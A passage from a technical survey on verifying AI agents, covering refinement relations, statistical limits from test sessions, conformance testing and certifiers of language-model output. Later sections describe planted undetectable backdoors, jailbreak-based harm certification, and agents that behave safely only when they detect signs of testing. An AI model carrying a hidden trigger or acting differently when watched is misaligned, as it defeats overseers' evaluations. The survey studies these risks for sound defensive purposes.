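which means that, however the agent starts, it can then stop. The responsive agent satisfies it and the committed agent does not. The Hennessy–Milner theorem states that if every state has finitely many successors for each action, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas.

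One half of the theorem follows by induction on the structure of formulas. For the other half, it is enough to show that the relation "satisfies the same formulas" is itself a bisimulation. Suppose s and t satisfy the same formulas and s has an a-step to s′, but none of t's a-successors t1, ..., tn satisfies the same formulas as s′. For each ti, choose a formula φi that is true of s′ and false of ti. Then ⟨a⟩(φ1 and ... and φn) is true of s and false of t, a contradiction. The proof requires t to have finitely many a-successors because a formula cannot join infinitely many parts.

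Two systems can each simulate the other without being bisimilar. Suppose a third agent usually starts in a state that allows both stop and finish, but occasionally starts in one that allows only finish. The responsive agent can match every step of the third agent, and the third agent can match every step of the responsive one by choosing its usual start. But in some sessions the operator cannot stop the third agent, and the same formula distinguishes the two agents.

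*The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (van Glabbeek, 1990) compares eleven ways of deciding that two systems behave alike, from trace equality, the coarsest, to bisimulation, the finest. Van Glabbeek explains many of them by what an observer can do. An observer who only watches actions can't distinguish the responsive agent from the committed one. An observer who can also block actions can block "finish" after the start. The responsive agent can then still stop, but the committed agent sometimes gets stuck. Recording which actions a system can refuse is therefore enough for this claim, and the developer doesn't need to prove bisimulation.

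Whether a stronger relation is needed also depends on what the traces record. Van Glabbeek notes in the longer version of his paper that all these distinctions disappear for deterministic systems. If a trace records every token that a language model reads or writes, including its reasoning, then two runs of one build with the same trace have the same text and the same possible continuations. An agent that decides in its reasoning to ignore stop commands then produces a different trace from one that doesn't. Traces that record only messages and tool calls, like those Kekatos and colleagues use, don't show this decision, and the agent can be like the committed one. A developer can record the reasoning or prove a stronger relation, though recorded text may not show every decision in a form a person would recognise.

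### When liveness is lost

Lynch and Vaandrager distinguish inclusion of finite traces from inclusion of all traces. In their example, one system repeats an action forever, while another can repeat it any finite number of times but has to end. The two systems have the same finite traces, but the claim "every run ends" holds only for the second. Proving inclusion of finite traces is therefore not enough to show that this claim carries over from one system to the other.

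Internal steps cause a similar problem, because a specification may match them by taking no step. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) give an example in which two threads each add a number to a shared counter. In the specification, each addition takes a single step and then returns. In the implementation, a thread reads the counter, tries to write the new value, and starts again if the write fails. With one published algorithm for these reads and writes, two threads that keep alternating can make each other's writes fail forever. A forward simulation still exists, because the specification can match every failed attempt by taking no step. The same kind of proof could succeed for an agent that endlessly revises its plan without acting.

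Derrick and colleagues fix this with a progress condition. The prover assigns each state of the implementation a value in an ordering with no infinite descending sequence. Whenever the implementation takes a step and the specification doesn't, the value must decrease. For an agent, the value could be the number of attempts left before it has to report failure. If the attempts have no limit, there may be no suitable value, in which case the proof rightly fails.

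Lamport and Merz point out that a specification that only restricts which steps a system may take also allows the system to stop taking steps. Their specification of a clock permits one that halts at twelve, unless it includes a separate requirement that the clock keep going. For the same reason, an agent that refuses everything meets most safety specifications, which can match its refusals by taking no step. Bisimulation would rule this agent out, because the agent would also have to match the specification's steps. But a bisimulation with the specification of NRW would also require the assistant to be capable of every session that NRW permits, including many useless ones. It is more practical to prove NRW by simulation and add a separate claim that the assistant responds to certain requests.

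### Deriving a program from its specification

The methods above compare two systems that already exist. Alternatively, a programmer can derive the program from the specification by steps that each preserve refinement. Ralph-Johan Back and Carroll Morgan developed the refinement calculus for this purpose, using Edsger Dijkstra's idea of a weakest precondition. For a program S and a condition Q, the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) describes the starting states from which S is certain to end in a state where Q holds. A program S′ refines S when

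wp(S, Q) implies wp(S′, Q), for every Q.

In other words, S′ guarantees everything S guarantees. Because wp requires termination, a program that might run forever cannot refine one that always terminates.

The calculus treats a specification as a program that may not be executable yet. For example, suppose an agent has a budget of x, and the specification is "if x ≥ 0, set y to some amount from 0 to x". Its weakest precondition for Q is that x ≥ 0 and Q holds for every y from 0 to x. The weakest precondition of the assignment y := x/2 is Q with x/2 in place of y. The first precondition implies the second, because x/2 is between 0 and x when x ≥ 0, so the assignment refines the specification. The assignment y := x + 1 does not refine it, because if Q is "y ≤ x", the specification guarantees Q for any x ≥ 0, but the assignment never makes it true. The calculus has general laws for such steps,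 and it allows a programmer to refine one part of a program without checking the rest again.

Nobody derives a neural network from a specification by applying laws of refinement. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce a numerical error on examples. A small error on those examples guarantees nothing about the network's behaviour on other inputs. Any proof that the network refines a useful specification therefore has to come after training, and nobody designed the weights to make such a proof possible.

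One specification, "set y to any text within the length limit", needs almost no proof. A network that always returns some text within the limit refines it, whatever its weights. The weakest precondition of this specification for Q is that Q holds for every possible text y. If engineers derive the scaffold on this assumption, its guarantees hold for any such network they put into it. The proof that the gate enforces NRW has this form. However, the method can't establish claims about the text itself, such as that it is honest, because the specification allows any text within the limit.

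### Relations that preserve hyperproperties

Refinement preserves a hyperproperty if the hyperproperty is subset-closed, and Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, give a condition that is easy to check from the formula. They write a hyperproperty of a system P as a series of quantifiers over P's runs, followed by a condition that relates those runs. If every quantifier is "for all", as in observational determinism, refinement preserves the hyperproperty. If the formula contains "there is", as in generalized noninterference, the hyperproperty is only guaranteed in general to carry over to a system with exactly the same behaviours as P.

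Requiring exact equality between the model and the system is often too strict, because implementation normally removes some of the choices the specification left open. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) offers another solution for data structures that several threads use at once. A scheduler decides which thread runs next and can use everything that has happened so far to do so.

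The example uses a stack, where a "pop" removes the most recently added item. One thread puts 0 on the stack and another puts 1. Each then pops an item into a public variable. A third thread waits until 0 and 1 are on the stack, adds 2, and then reads a secret bit. In the specification, each operation happens in a single step, and no scheduler can ensure that the first thread's public variable always equals the secret.

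In a published implementation, a pop first records the top of the stack and then searches downwards from there. The scheduler lets 0 and then 1 be pushed, and pauses both pops just after they have recorded the top. It then runs the third thread, which reads the secret. The paused pops will not find the 2, because it lies above where they start searching. If the secret is 1, the scheduler lets the first thread search first, and that thread gets 1. If the secret is 0, the scheduler lets the second thread search first, and it takes the 1, leaving 0 for the first thread. The public variable now always equals the secret, although the implementation refines the specification in the ordinary sense.

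Attiya and Enea say that an object O1 strongly observationally refines O2 if, for every program P and every deterministic scheduler for P with O1, some deterministic scheduler for P with O2 produces the same set of observable traces. They count a program as satisfying a hyperproperty only if it does so under every deterministic scheduler. Since the two sets of traces are equal, any hyperproperty that P satisfies with O2 also holds with O1.

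This does not contradict the example of π, the system that outputs 0, 1 or its secret bit. Under Attiya and Enea's definition, π would fail the secrecy policy from the beginning, because a scheduler that knows the secret could always choose to output it. Their definition preserves every hyperproperty, but it requires the specification to meet a much stricter condition.

For finite traces, Attiya and Enea prove that strong observational refinement holds exactly when there is a forward simulation. A backward simulation is not enough because it may match an early step in a way that depends on later events, while a scheduler's choices can depend only on what has already happened. Derrick and colleagues show that a forward simulation is not enough for infinite traces, since the endless retries in their example violate a hyperproperty that the specification satisfies. A forward simulation with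 their progress condition does imply strong observational refinement, but they leave open whether the converse holds. *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications* (2024) also proves an equivalence with forward simulation, for its own definition of a scheduler.

When there is no forward simulation, a developer can choose a less abstract specification. For instance, Attiya and Enea replace a specification that takes one instantaneous snapshot of memory with one that takes several and returns any of them. The new specification makes explicit the choice that a scheduler could exploit, so anyone who reasons from it has to account for that choice. In an agent, the order in which tool results arrive is a similar choice, and an outsider who controls a tool may be able to influence it.

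### Preservation in every environment

A proof about a component often assumes that the surrounding software follows the rules of the source language. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) describes a cryptographic library whose source code provably never reveals a server's private key. After compilation, a developer links the library into a large C application. An attacker who takes over the application through a memory error can read the key directly, which no caller could do in the source language.

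A component P robustly satisfies a property if it satisfies the property in every environment C, where C[P] is the combined program. Compilation turns P into P↓, and it robustly preserves trace properties if, for every property that P robustly satisfies in the source language, P↓ also robustly satisfies it in the target language. Abate and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition that doesn't mention properties:

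for every P, every target environment C and every trace t of C[P↓], some source environment C′ makes t a trace of C′[P].

Every attack on the compiled component must also be possible against its source. To preserve only safety properties, it is enough to reproduce each finite beginning of an attack.

For hyperproperties, a single source environment has to reproduce all the traces together. An environment that has to reproduce only one leak can contain the right guess for the secret, but a fixed guess fails when the same environment has to reproduce two runs with different secrets. Abate and colleagues construct a compiler that robustly preserves every trace property but breaks a form of noninterference, because private variables become readable after compilation. To robustly preserve all hyperproperties, the compiled program has to reproduce the source's set of traces exactly, so a compiler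 could not even replace an arbitrary choice of thread order with a fixed one.

The proof about the assistant's gate holds for any network, but it doesn't cover another program on the same computer that calls the messaging service directly or changes the gate's record of which files the assistant has opened. The engineers can extend the guarantee by running the gate as a separate process and giving it the only credentials for the messaging service. They then have to prove that these protections work, which may be harder than proving that the gate's logic is correct.

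### When the two levels use different events

A translation from the assistant's log entries to the file reads and network writes of NRW can hide problems. Lamport and Schneider give the example of a screen that can be described as characters or as pixels. If the translation from pixels to characters ignores some details, a proof that the characters reveal no secret doesn't show that the pixels reveal none.

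Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, start from a relation s ~ t between source traces and target traces. Compilation is correct for this relation if every trace t of the compiled program has a related trace s of the source program. The relation then gives two translations of properties:

- A source property πS becomes the set of target traces that are related to at least one trace in πS. This is what the compiled program is certain to satisfy if the source program satisfies πS.
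- A target property πT becomes the set of source traces whose related target traces are all in πT. This is what someone must prove about the source to be certain of πT.

The second translation is useful for the assistant because the company cares about what happens on the real network. Suppose the specification's event "update the calendar" relates to two events in the logs, saving an entry and emailing an invitation to an outside guest, which is a network write. A source trace in which the assistant reads a file and then updates the calendar fails the translated rule, because one of the traces related to it breaks NRW. The company has to either forbid calendar updates after a file read or describe those updates in more detail.

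Translating a target property can also show that reasoning about the source cannot establish it. For example, compiled programs can run out of memory, but many source languages have no event for this. If πT forbids running out of memory, its translation contains no source traces. A relation can also be too permissive. If it relates every source trace to every target trace, then every compiler of programs that have at least one trace is correct by definition. The relation is part of the safety claim, and reviewers should examine it as closely as the proof.

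### Small differences at every step

None of the relations discussed so far preserves rates in general, because they compare which traces are possible, not how probable they are. Probabilistic bisimulation compares the probabilities of individual steps. In its exact form, it groups states into classes such that states in the same class look the same to an observer and have equal probabilities of moving into each class. Two systems that start in the same class give every finite trace the same probability. Quantization changes nearly all of a model's probabilities slightly, so a quantized copy will rarely match the original exactly.

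Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context*, study a version that allows an error e at each step. Two related states must look the same. If one of them moves into some set of states with probability p, the other has to move into the set of those states' partners with probability at least p − e. They prove that, over T steps, the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of traces differ by at most

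1 − (1 − e)^T.

This is because we can imagine running the two systems side by side, with their random choices linked so that at each step they move to matching states with probability at least 1 − e. They still match after T steps with probability at least (1 − e)^T. Only runs in which they stop matching can make the probability of a set of traces differ between the two systems.

With e = 0.001 and T = 200 steps, the bound is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If the evaluated model breaks a rule in 0.1% of sessions, the bound guarantees only that the other copy breaks it in at most about 18.2%. To keep the added risk below 1% over 200 steps, e must be no more than about 0.00005. The bound also depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, a session of 10,000 tokens with e = 0.0001 gives a bound of 63%.

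Bian and Abate show that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, one system has a probability e of failing at each step and the other never fails. Many pairs of systems are much closer than the bound allows, for instance because they differ only in their choice between synonyms. The bound is most useful for short runs. In a small model of the weather, Bian and Abate divided a continuous measure of humidity into 1,000 bands and calculated a 36.54% chance of two rainy days in a row within three days. Their theorem guaranteed this figure to within 0.3 percentage points, and the actual error was about 0.04.

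The error e must bound the difference between every pair of related states, so an average difference measured on test prompts is not a valid value. The definition of the relation also matters, because some papers use a weaker one that doesn't compare all sets of states. Bian and Abate construct a long chain of states in which each differs only slightly from the next. Under the weaker definition, the whole chain counts as a single block, so two states that lead to opposite ends of it are related. From one of these states the system is certain to reach the target within two steps, and from the other it is certain not to, however small e is.

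### What each relation preserves

The table shows whether a claim that holds for the specification also holds for the system. Branching-time claims concern the tree of possible futures from each state. The logic CTL* can express both "on every path" and "on some path", while its fragment ACTL* can express only "on every path". The modal mu-calculus extends Hennessy and Milner's logic with repetition, and PCTL adds probabilities to a branching-time logic. The entries for ACTL*, CTL* and the mu-calculus assume that every state has a next step and that the relation matches single steps with single steps. If a relation can skip internal steps, claims about the next step may not carry over.

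| Relation | Safety | Liveness | Hyperproperties | Branching-time claims | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion of finite traces | Yes | No | Hypersafety | No | No |
| Inclusion of complete traces, finite and infinite | Yes | Yes | Subset-closed | No | No |
| Backward simulation | Yes | Not in general | Hypersafety | No | No |
| Refinement mapping or forward simulation | Yes | Only with conditions on progress and halting | Hypersafety; all subset-closed ones under the same conditions | ACTL* | No |
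| Equality of complete traces | Yes | Yes | All | No | No |
| Strong observational refinement, with infinite traces | Yes | Yes | All that hold under every deterministic scheduler | Not in general | Only for the program's own random choices |
| Bisimulation | Yes | Yes | All | CTL* and the modal mu-calculus | No |
| Exact probabilistic bisimulation | Yes | Yes | All, including probabilistic ones | PCTL | Yes |
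| Approximate probabilistic bisimulation with error e | Only up to the bound | Only with a deadline, up to the bound | Not exactly | Not exactly | To within 1 − (1 − e)^T over T steps |

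## How much a finite set of tests shows

Suppose the vendor of the example assistant runs 3,000 test sessions, and the assistant never breaks NRW, the rule against sending a message after opening a file. Assume for now that the assistant is one fixed build and behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. These results then put an upper limit on how often the assistant plausibly breaks the rule.

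### Zero failures in n trials

Let p be the probability that a session breaks the rule. If the sessions are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 sessions the limit is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. An assistant at this limit would break the rule about 1,000 times in a million sessions.

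The 95% means that a developer who always calculates the limit this way will get a limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this assistant's true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. That chance also depends on how plausible different rates were before the tests.

A small sample gives only a weak upper limit on the error rate, even when every trial passes. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, a 2026 paper on when models should decline to answer, no errors in 41 cases gives an upper limit of 7%, and no errors in 22 cases gives 13%. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes a deployer who can tolerate one forbidden response a year and therefore needs a rate of about one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure, or 95 years at one trial per second.

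The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to tests in which some trials fail. With k failures, the limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.16%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this method to set an upper limit on the share of attacks that a safety filter misses. Papers that report both a lower and an upper limit usually allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which gives an upper limit of 0.12% for 3,000 trials without a failure.

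The calculation assumes that the vendor chose the system before testing it. Suppose the vendor tries 20 versions, each with a true violation rate of 0.1%, and releases one that passes all 3,000 sessions. The chance that at least one version passes is about 64%, so a clean record is no longer surprising. To correct for this, the vendor can divide the 5% chance of error among the 20 versions, but each version then needs about 6,000 clean sessions to support the same 0.1% limit.

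Whoever judges the sessions can also make mistakes. If a judge misses half of all violations, 3,000 sessions with no detected violations give an upper limit of 0.2% on the true rate.

### When the tests differ from real use

The limit applies to the distribution the testers drew their sessions from. It applies to real use only if real sessions come from the same distribution, and testers who write their own prompts have no particular reason to expect that.

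Take the earlier example of an assistant that breaks NRW after opening any file in the untested "Legal" folder, and suppose that 1% of real sessions open one. The tests can all pass, yet the assistant will break the rule at least 10,000 times in a million real sessions. More generally, let w be the share of real use that the tests leave out, and suppose the tests represent the rest correctly. If L is the limit from the tests, the limit for real use is

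w + (1 − w)L.

With w = 1% and L = 0.1%, this is about 1.1%, and more testing of the same kind can't bring it below 1%.

If the tests include every kind of session but in the wrong proportions, a weaker guarantee still holds. When no kind of session is more than c times as common in real use as in the tests, the violation rate in real use is at most c times the rate in the tests. With c = 5, the vendor's limit becomes 0.5%.

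Repeating the same prompts adds little evidence about how an assistant handles other prompts. If a vendor runs 30 prompts 100 times each, the 3,000 sessions show how much its assistant's responses vary on those prompts, but they still cover only 30 prompts. Suppose the assistant always fails on 5% of the prompts that users write. A random sample of 30 prompts has a 21% chance of including none of them.

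*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how far error rates can exceed an intended limit on new data. Small models stated their confidence in each answer, and the experimenters chose a confidence threshold above which a model could answer without help. They set the thresholds on ARC, a set of school science questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 20%, and then applied them to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The error rate on TruthfulQA was 21.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, 30.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 49.6% for Llama 3.1-8B. The ARC results alone would not have revealed which model would exceed the limit most.

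Attackers are a harder case because they don't draw their prompts from any fixed distribution. Someone who finds a prompt that makes the assistant break the rule can use it repeatedly, however rarely the assistant breaks the rule in ordinary use.

### Conformance testing and the number of states

Engineers who test telephone switches and network protocols often want to know whether an implementation matches its specification on every sequence of inputs. Testing for this is called conformance testing. The usual theory treats the specification and the implementation as deterministic machines with finitely many states, where each input produces an output and leads to a next state.

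Without further assumptions, no finite set of tests can settle the question. If the longest test has N inputs, an implementation can match the specification for the first N inputs and then do something else, as Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*.

A bound on the number of states changes this. Two machines with at most n states that differ at all must differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs, so testing every sequence of that length is enough. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a much cheaper method. Each of their tests has three parts:

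1. a sequence that leads to a chosen state of the specification;
2. an arbitrary sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, where k is the number of extra states that the implementation might have;
3. a sequence that helps to tell the specification's states apart, to check that the implementation has reached the right one.

If the implementation has at most k more states than the specification, it passes all these tests only if the two are equivalent. For a specification with s states and d possible inputs, *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) puts the worst-case total length of the tests on the order of s³ · d^(k+1).

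The exponential growth comes from machines that work like combination locks. The correct input moves the lock one state forward and any other input sends it back to the start, so only one sequence reaches the last state. Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, uses such a lock to explain why k extra states multiply the length of the tests by d^k. If a language model reads one of 50,000 tokens at each step, d is 50,000:

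| Extra states | Factor by which the tests grow | Time for that many tests at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 4 years |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^18 | 200,000 years |

Four extra states are very few. Vaandrager and Melse note that adding one true-or-false variable to a program can double its number of states. A language model that always picks the most likely token and reads at most 1,000 tokens is also a finite machine, so in principle the theorem applies to it. But it can read about 10^4,699 different texts of that length, and each might put it in a different state.

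Conformance testing suits the assistant's gate much better. NRW's specification has two states, and the gate needs to distinguish only three kinds of input: opening a file, requesting a message and anything else. Allowing for two extra states, the formula gives a few hundred inputs. The engineers could run these in a moment, and the result would be conclusive if the bound on the gate's states is correct. They can check that bound by reading the gate's code, but they have no comparable way to check a bound for the network by reading its weights.

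Vaandrager and Melse also replace the bound on states with a more realistic assumption. They suppose that every state of the implementation can be reached by some familiar sequence, such as one that reaches a state of the specification, followed by at most k more inputs. Machines that meet this condition can have exponentially many extra states, and they prove that several standard methods already detect every fault in them. But the number of tests still grows exponentially with k. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, finding a fault that appears only after a particular ten-token phrase would take far too many tests.

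### Checking a property without a model of the system

Often the tester has no complete specification to compare the system with, only a rule such as NRW. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) show in *Black Box Checking* how to test whether a system follows such a rule when its internal structure is unknown. They assume that the system is deterministic and has at most n states, and that the tester knows its possible inputs and can always reset it.

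The method builds a tentative model of the system from its responses and checks whether the model satisfies the rule. If it does not, the tester runs the violating sequence on the real system. If the real system also breaks the rule, the search ends. Otherwise, the tester uses its response to correct the model. When the model satisfies the rule, the tester compares it with the system by conformance testing, assuming the system has more and more states, up to n. The tester uses any difference to improve the model. If the tester reaches n without finding a difference, the system satisfies the rule.

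Peled and colleagues prove that with d inputs, any method needs on the order of d^(n−1) steps in the worst case, again because the system could contain a combination lock.

The method is still useful without a bound on the number of states. A tester can run it for as long as time allows, and any violation of a safety property that it finds is real. If it finds none, then either the system satisfies the property, or both the system and the shortest violation exceed a certain size, which grows with the time spent. This conclusion is weaker than a proof but more informative than "no failures found".

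Starting a new session usually resets a language model, as long as the assistant keeps no memory between sessions. Random sampling violates the assumption of determinism, so a tester would have to repeat each sequence many times. The main obstacle, as in conformance testing, is the number of inputs and states.

### Certifying the output of language models

Recent certifiers for language models bound how often a model breaks a rule on one prompt or under a stated distribution of prompts, but they don't cover every input. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, call the guarantee over a distribution "distributional" and place it between empirical guarantees, which cover tested inputs, and universal ones, which cover every possible action.

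For a single prompt, a tester with access to the model's probabilities can bound the probability that a response satisfies a rule more reliably than by drawing samples. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. It adds up the probabilities of the complete responses that satisfy the rule and, separately, of those that violate it. If these totals are 0.70 and 0.12, the remaining 0.18 belongs to responses that the search has not yet resolved, so the probability of satisfying the rule must lie between 0.70 and 0.88. This range is certain, unlike a 95% confidence interval calculated from samples.

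They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, covering leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, with 300 prompts for each task. A prompt counts as risky if the model has less than a 90% chance of satisfying the rule, and as safe otherwise. On the toxicity task, the method proved that 281 prompts were risky for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen3-4B, it proved that 54 were risky and 142 were safe, but could not classify the other 104.

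Across the five models, BEAVER certified toxicity prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as a sampling method did. But the sampling method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the responses it had drawn. A tester who accepts a small chance of error needs far fewer samples. If a prompt leads to a violation half the time, 20 samples are almost always enough to show that the rate exceeds 10%.

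The method is much weaker at showing that violations are rare. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, it left an average of about 22% of the probability unresolved, even though responses had at most 32 tokens. By comparison, 3,000 clean samples from one prompt would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate for that prompt is at most 0.1%. Wadhwa and colleagues' results also apply only to the exact weights they checked and to one sampling setting, so a compressed copy would need its own check.

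Whether a test finds harmful responses can depend heavily on the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. In an example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, a model gave no harmful responses to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 but gave four at 1.0. The paper's method searches the same kind of tree for harmful responses, guided by a direction in the model's internal activations. Even if the guide is poor, the total probability of the harmful responses it finds is a guaranteed lower bound on the risk, which can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

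*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model produces rare harmful responses by sampling from a second distribution q, which produces them more often than the target model's distribution p. It weights each harmful sample x by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the difference. This can take far fewer samples than drawing from the target model directly, but the estimate can be much too low if q rarely produces a kind of harm that the target model does produce. The experiments cover single questions to models that do not reason before answering, so they provide little evidence about long agent sessions.

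Testing single prompts is also a poor substitute for testing conversations. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions related to each of 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime. Their certifier, C3LLM, links questions with similar meanings and draws random conversations from the resulting graph. For each goal and each way of drawing conversations, they sampled 50 conversations, used GPT-4o to judge the responses, and calculated a 95% interval for the probability of a catastrophic response.

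The results depend heavily on the distribution of questions. The first column below is for random questions, some preceded by a "jailbreak", which is text meant to keep the model from refusing. The second is for a sequence of related questions that ends close to the harmful goal. Both columns show medians over the cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Related questions ending near the goal |
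|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7.1% | 0.1% to 10.6% |

Jailbreaks were the more effective attack on DeepSeek-R1 but the less effective one on Claude Sonnet 4. A report that tested only jailbreaks would have made Claude look considerably safer than one that tested only the other attack. Nova Premier had no failures in 50 conversations, which gives an interval of 0% to 7.1%, so even the best result in the table is compatible with a catastrophic response in one conversation out of 15.

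Since so much depends on the distribution, it helps to write it down in a form others can inspect. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for this. A Lumos program describes scenarios as a graph, draws random parts of the graph independently, and turns each part into a prompt or an image. A certifier then calculates limits on the probability of a failure. In one test, the vision-language model Qwen-VL had at least a 90% chance of giving an incorrect or unsafe response in scenarios where a car turns right in the rain. In another, which combined Lumos with BEAVER, Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. Reviewers can see exactly what each distribution contains, though they may disagree about whether it resembles real use.

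Wadhwa and colleagues also combine the two kinds of bound. They draw prompts at random, use their tree search on each, and apply the Clopper–Pearson method to the share that is risky. On the privacy task, a prompt is risky if it leads the model to reveal an address from a set of leaked emails more than 10% of the time. They conclude with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their distribution are risky.

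### Behaviour that queries cannot find

Even a very large number of well-chosen tests may not find a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. A ten-token password that triggers the behaviour has about 10^47 possible values if the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) uses cryptography to prove a stronger result.

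"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a dishonest contractor who trains a classifier for a client and adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. If an input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever answer the contractor wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as an honest classifier. A tester who found an input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature. So if secure signature schemes exist, as most cryptographers believe, no tester with a feasible amount of computing power can find such an input by queries alone, except with negligible probability.

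A tester with the weights might still find the signature check by inspecting them. Goldwasser and her co-authors also describe backdoors that stay hidden from such a tester, but only for particular training methods based on random features and under additional cryptographic assumptions.

The theorem concerns models that someone has deliberately tampered with. It does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, or how often ordinarily trained models contain hidden harmful behaviour. It is also consistent with the limit from 3,000 clean sessions, because a valid signature is extremely unlikely to appear by chance in ordinary use. But a client who doesn't trust the contractor cannot establish from queries alone that the classifier is safe on every input.

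### Finding failures efficiently

These limits matter less when the aim is to find common failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n random trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the assistant breaks NRW in 1% of sessions, 300 trials have about a 95% chance of revealing the failure, and 3,000 are practically certain to. For a failure that occurs once in a million sessions, 3,000 trials have only a 0.3% chance. A vendor can therefore rule out common failures with relatively few tests, provided the tests resemble real use.

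Testers can also do much better than random trials if they use what they learn from earlier tests. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tried black-box checking on 77 models of real protocol implementations and controllers. By checking every intermediate guess at the system's model against the rules, they found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed when they checked only the finished model. In the hardest set of benchmarks, where they often could not learn the whole system, they still found 94% of the violations of safety properties. One controller had 3,966 states, but guesses with an average of 29 states were enough to show that it broke 5 of its 17 rules. Peled and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect such results, which is that testers can find any existing error in polynomial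 time in almost all randomly generated machines, with combination locks as rare exceptions.

These systems are deterministic and have at most about 200 inputs, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. The advantage of a targeted search carries over more easily, because one recorded violation refutes the claim that a model never breaks a rule, however the tester found it. But sessions chosen because they seemed likely to fail are not a random sample of real use, so their failure rate does not estimate the rate users will see. A vendor who wants to find failures and also put an upper limit on how often they occur needs a separate random sample for the second purpose.

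## Checking whether the system behaves differently when tested

The vendor's 3,000 clean sessions put a limit of about 0.1% on how often the example assistant breaks NRW, assuming that it behaves the same in a test as in real use. Let p_test be the probability of a violation in a tested session, and p_use the probability in the same kind of session with a real user. The formula 3/n limits p_test, but it limits p_use only if the assistant's behaviour doesn't depend on whether someone is testing it. This requirement is separate from the sessions being independent of one another, and running more tests doesn't help meet it.

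Evaluation awareness can remove this independence without anything like suspicion in the model. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes fragility, where a model merely relies on regular features of tests, from strategic dependence, where it uses those features to pursue different objectives in different settings, but treats them alike because both can produce the same test data.

A simulation in the same paper shows how large the error can be. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Visible guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the deployment layouts. The first agent always avoids the lava. The second takes the safe path when it detects guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. In 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.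 The Clopper–Pearson method, applied to the test episodes, would have put an upper limit of about 0.014% on the second agent's failure rate.

### What a passed test identifies

Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes this situation in general. A hypothesis θ describes how an agent behaves in every possible interaction. It determines a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability that the agent takes action a given the history h and a signal z. The signal is anything the agent can observe that correlates with being tested, such as a standard safety preamble or an odd tool. The agent is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on z.

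The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour only on a finite set of histories, H_E.
2. Policies are able to depend on z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, have policies that agree on H_E for every value of z that can occur in the test, but disagree on some other history.

Write o_i for the tester's i-th input and a_i for the agent's response. The probability that the test produces a particular history h_t is

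P_θ(h_t) = ∫ P(z | E) · Π P(o_i | h_{i−1}) · π_θ(a_i | h_{i−1}, o_i, z) dz,

where the product runs over the steps of the history. The test E fixes how often each signal occurs, and the tester's protocol fixes the inputs. Only the policy depends on the hypothesis, and by the third assumption θ and θ′ have the same policy here. Both therefore give every possible set of test data the same probability, and no rule for interpreting the data can tell them apart.

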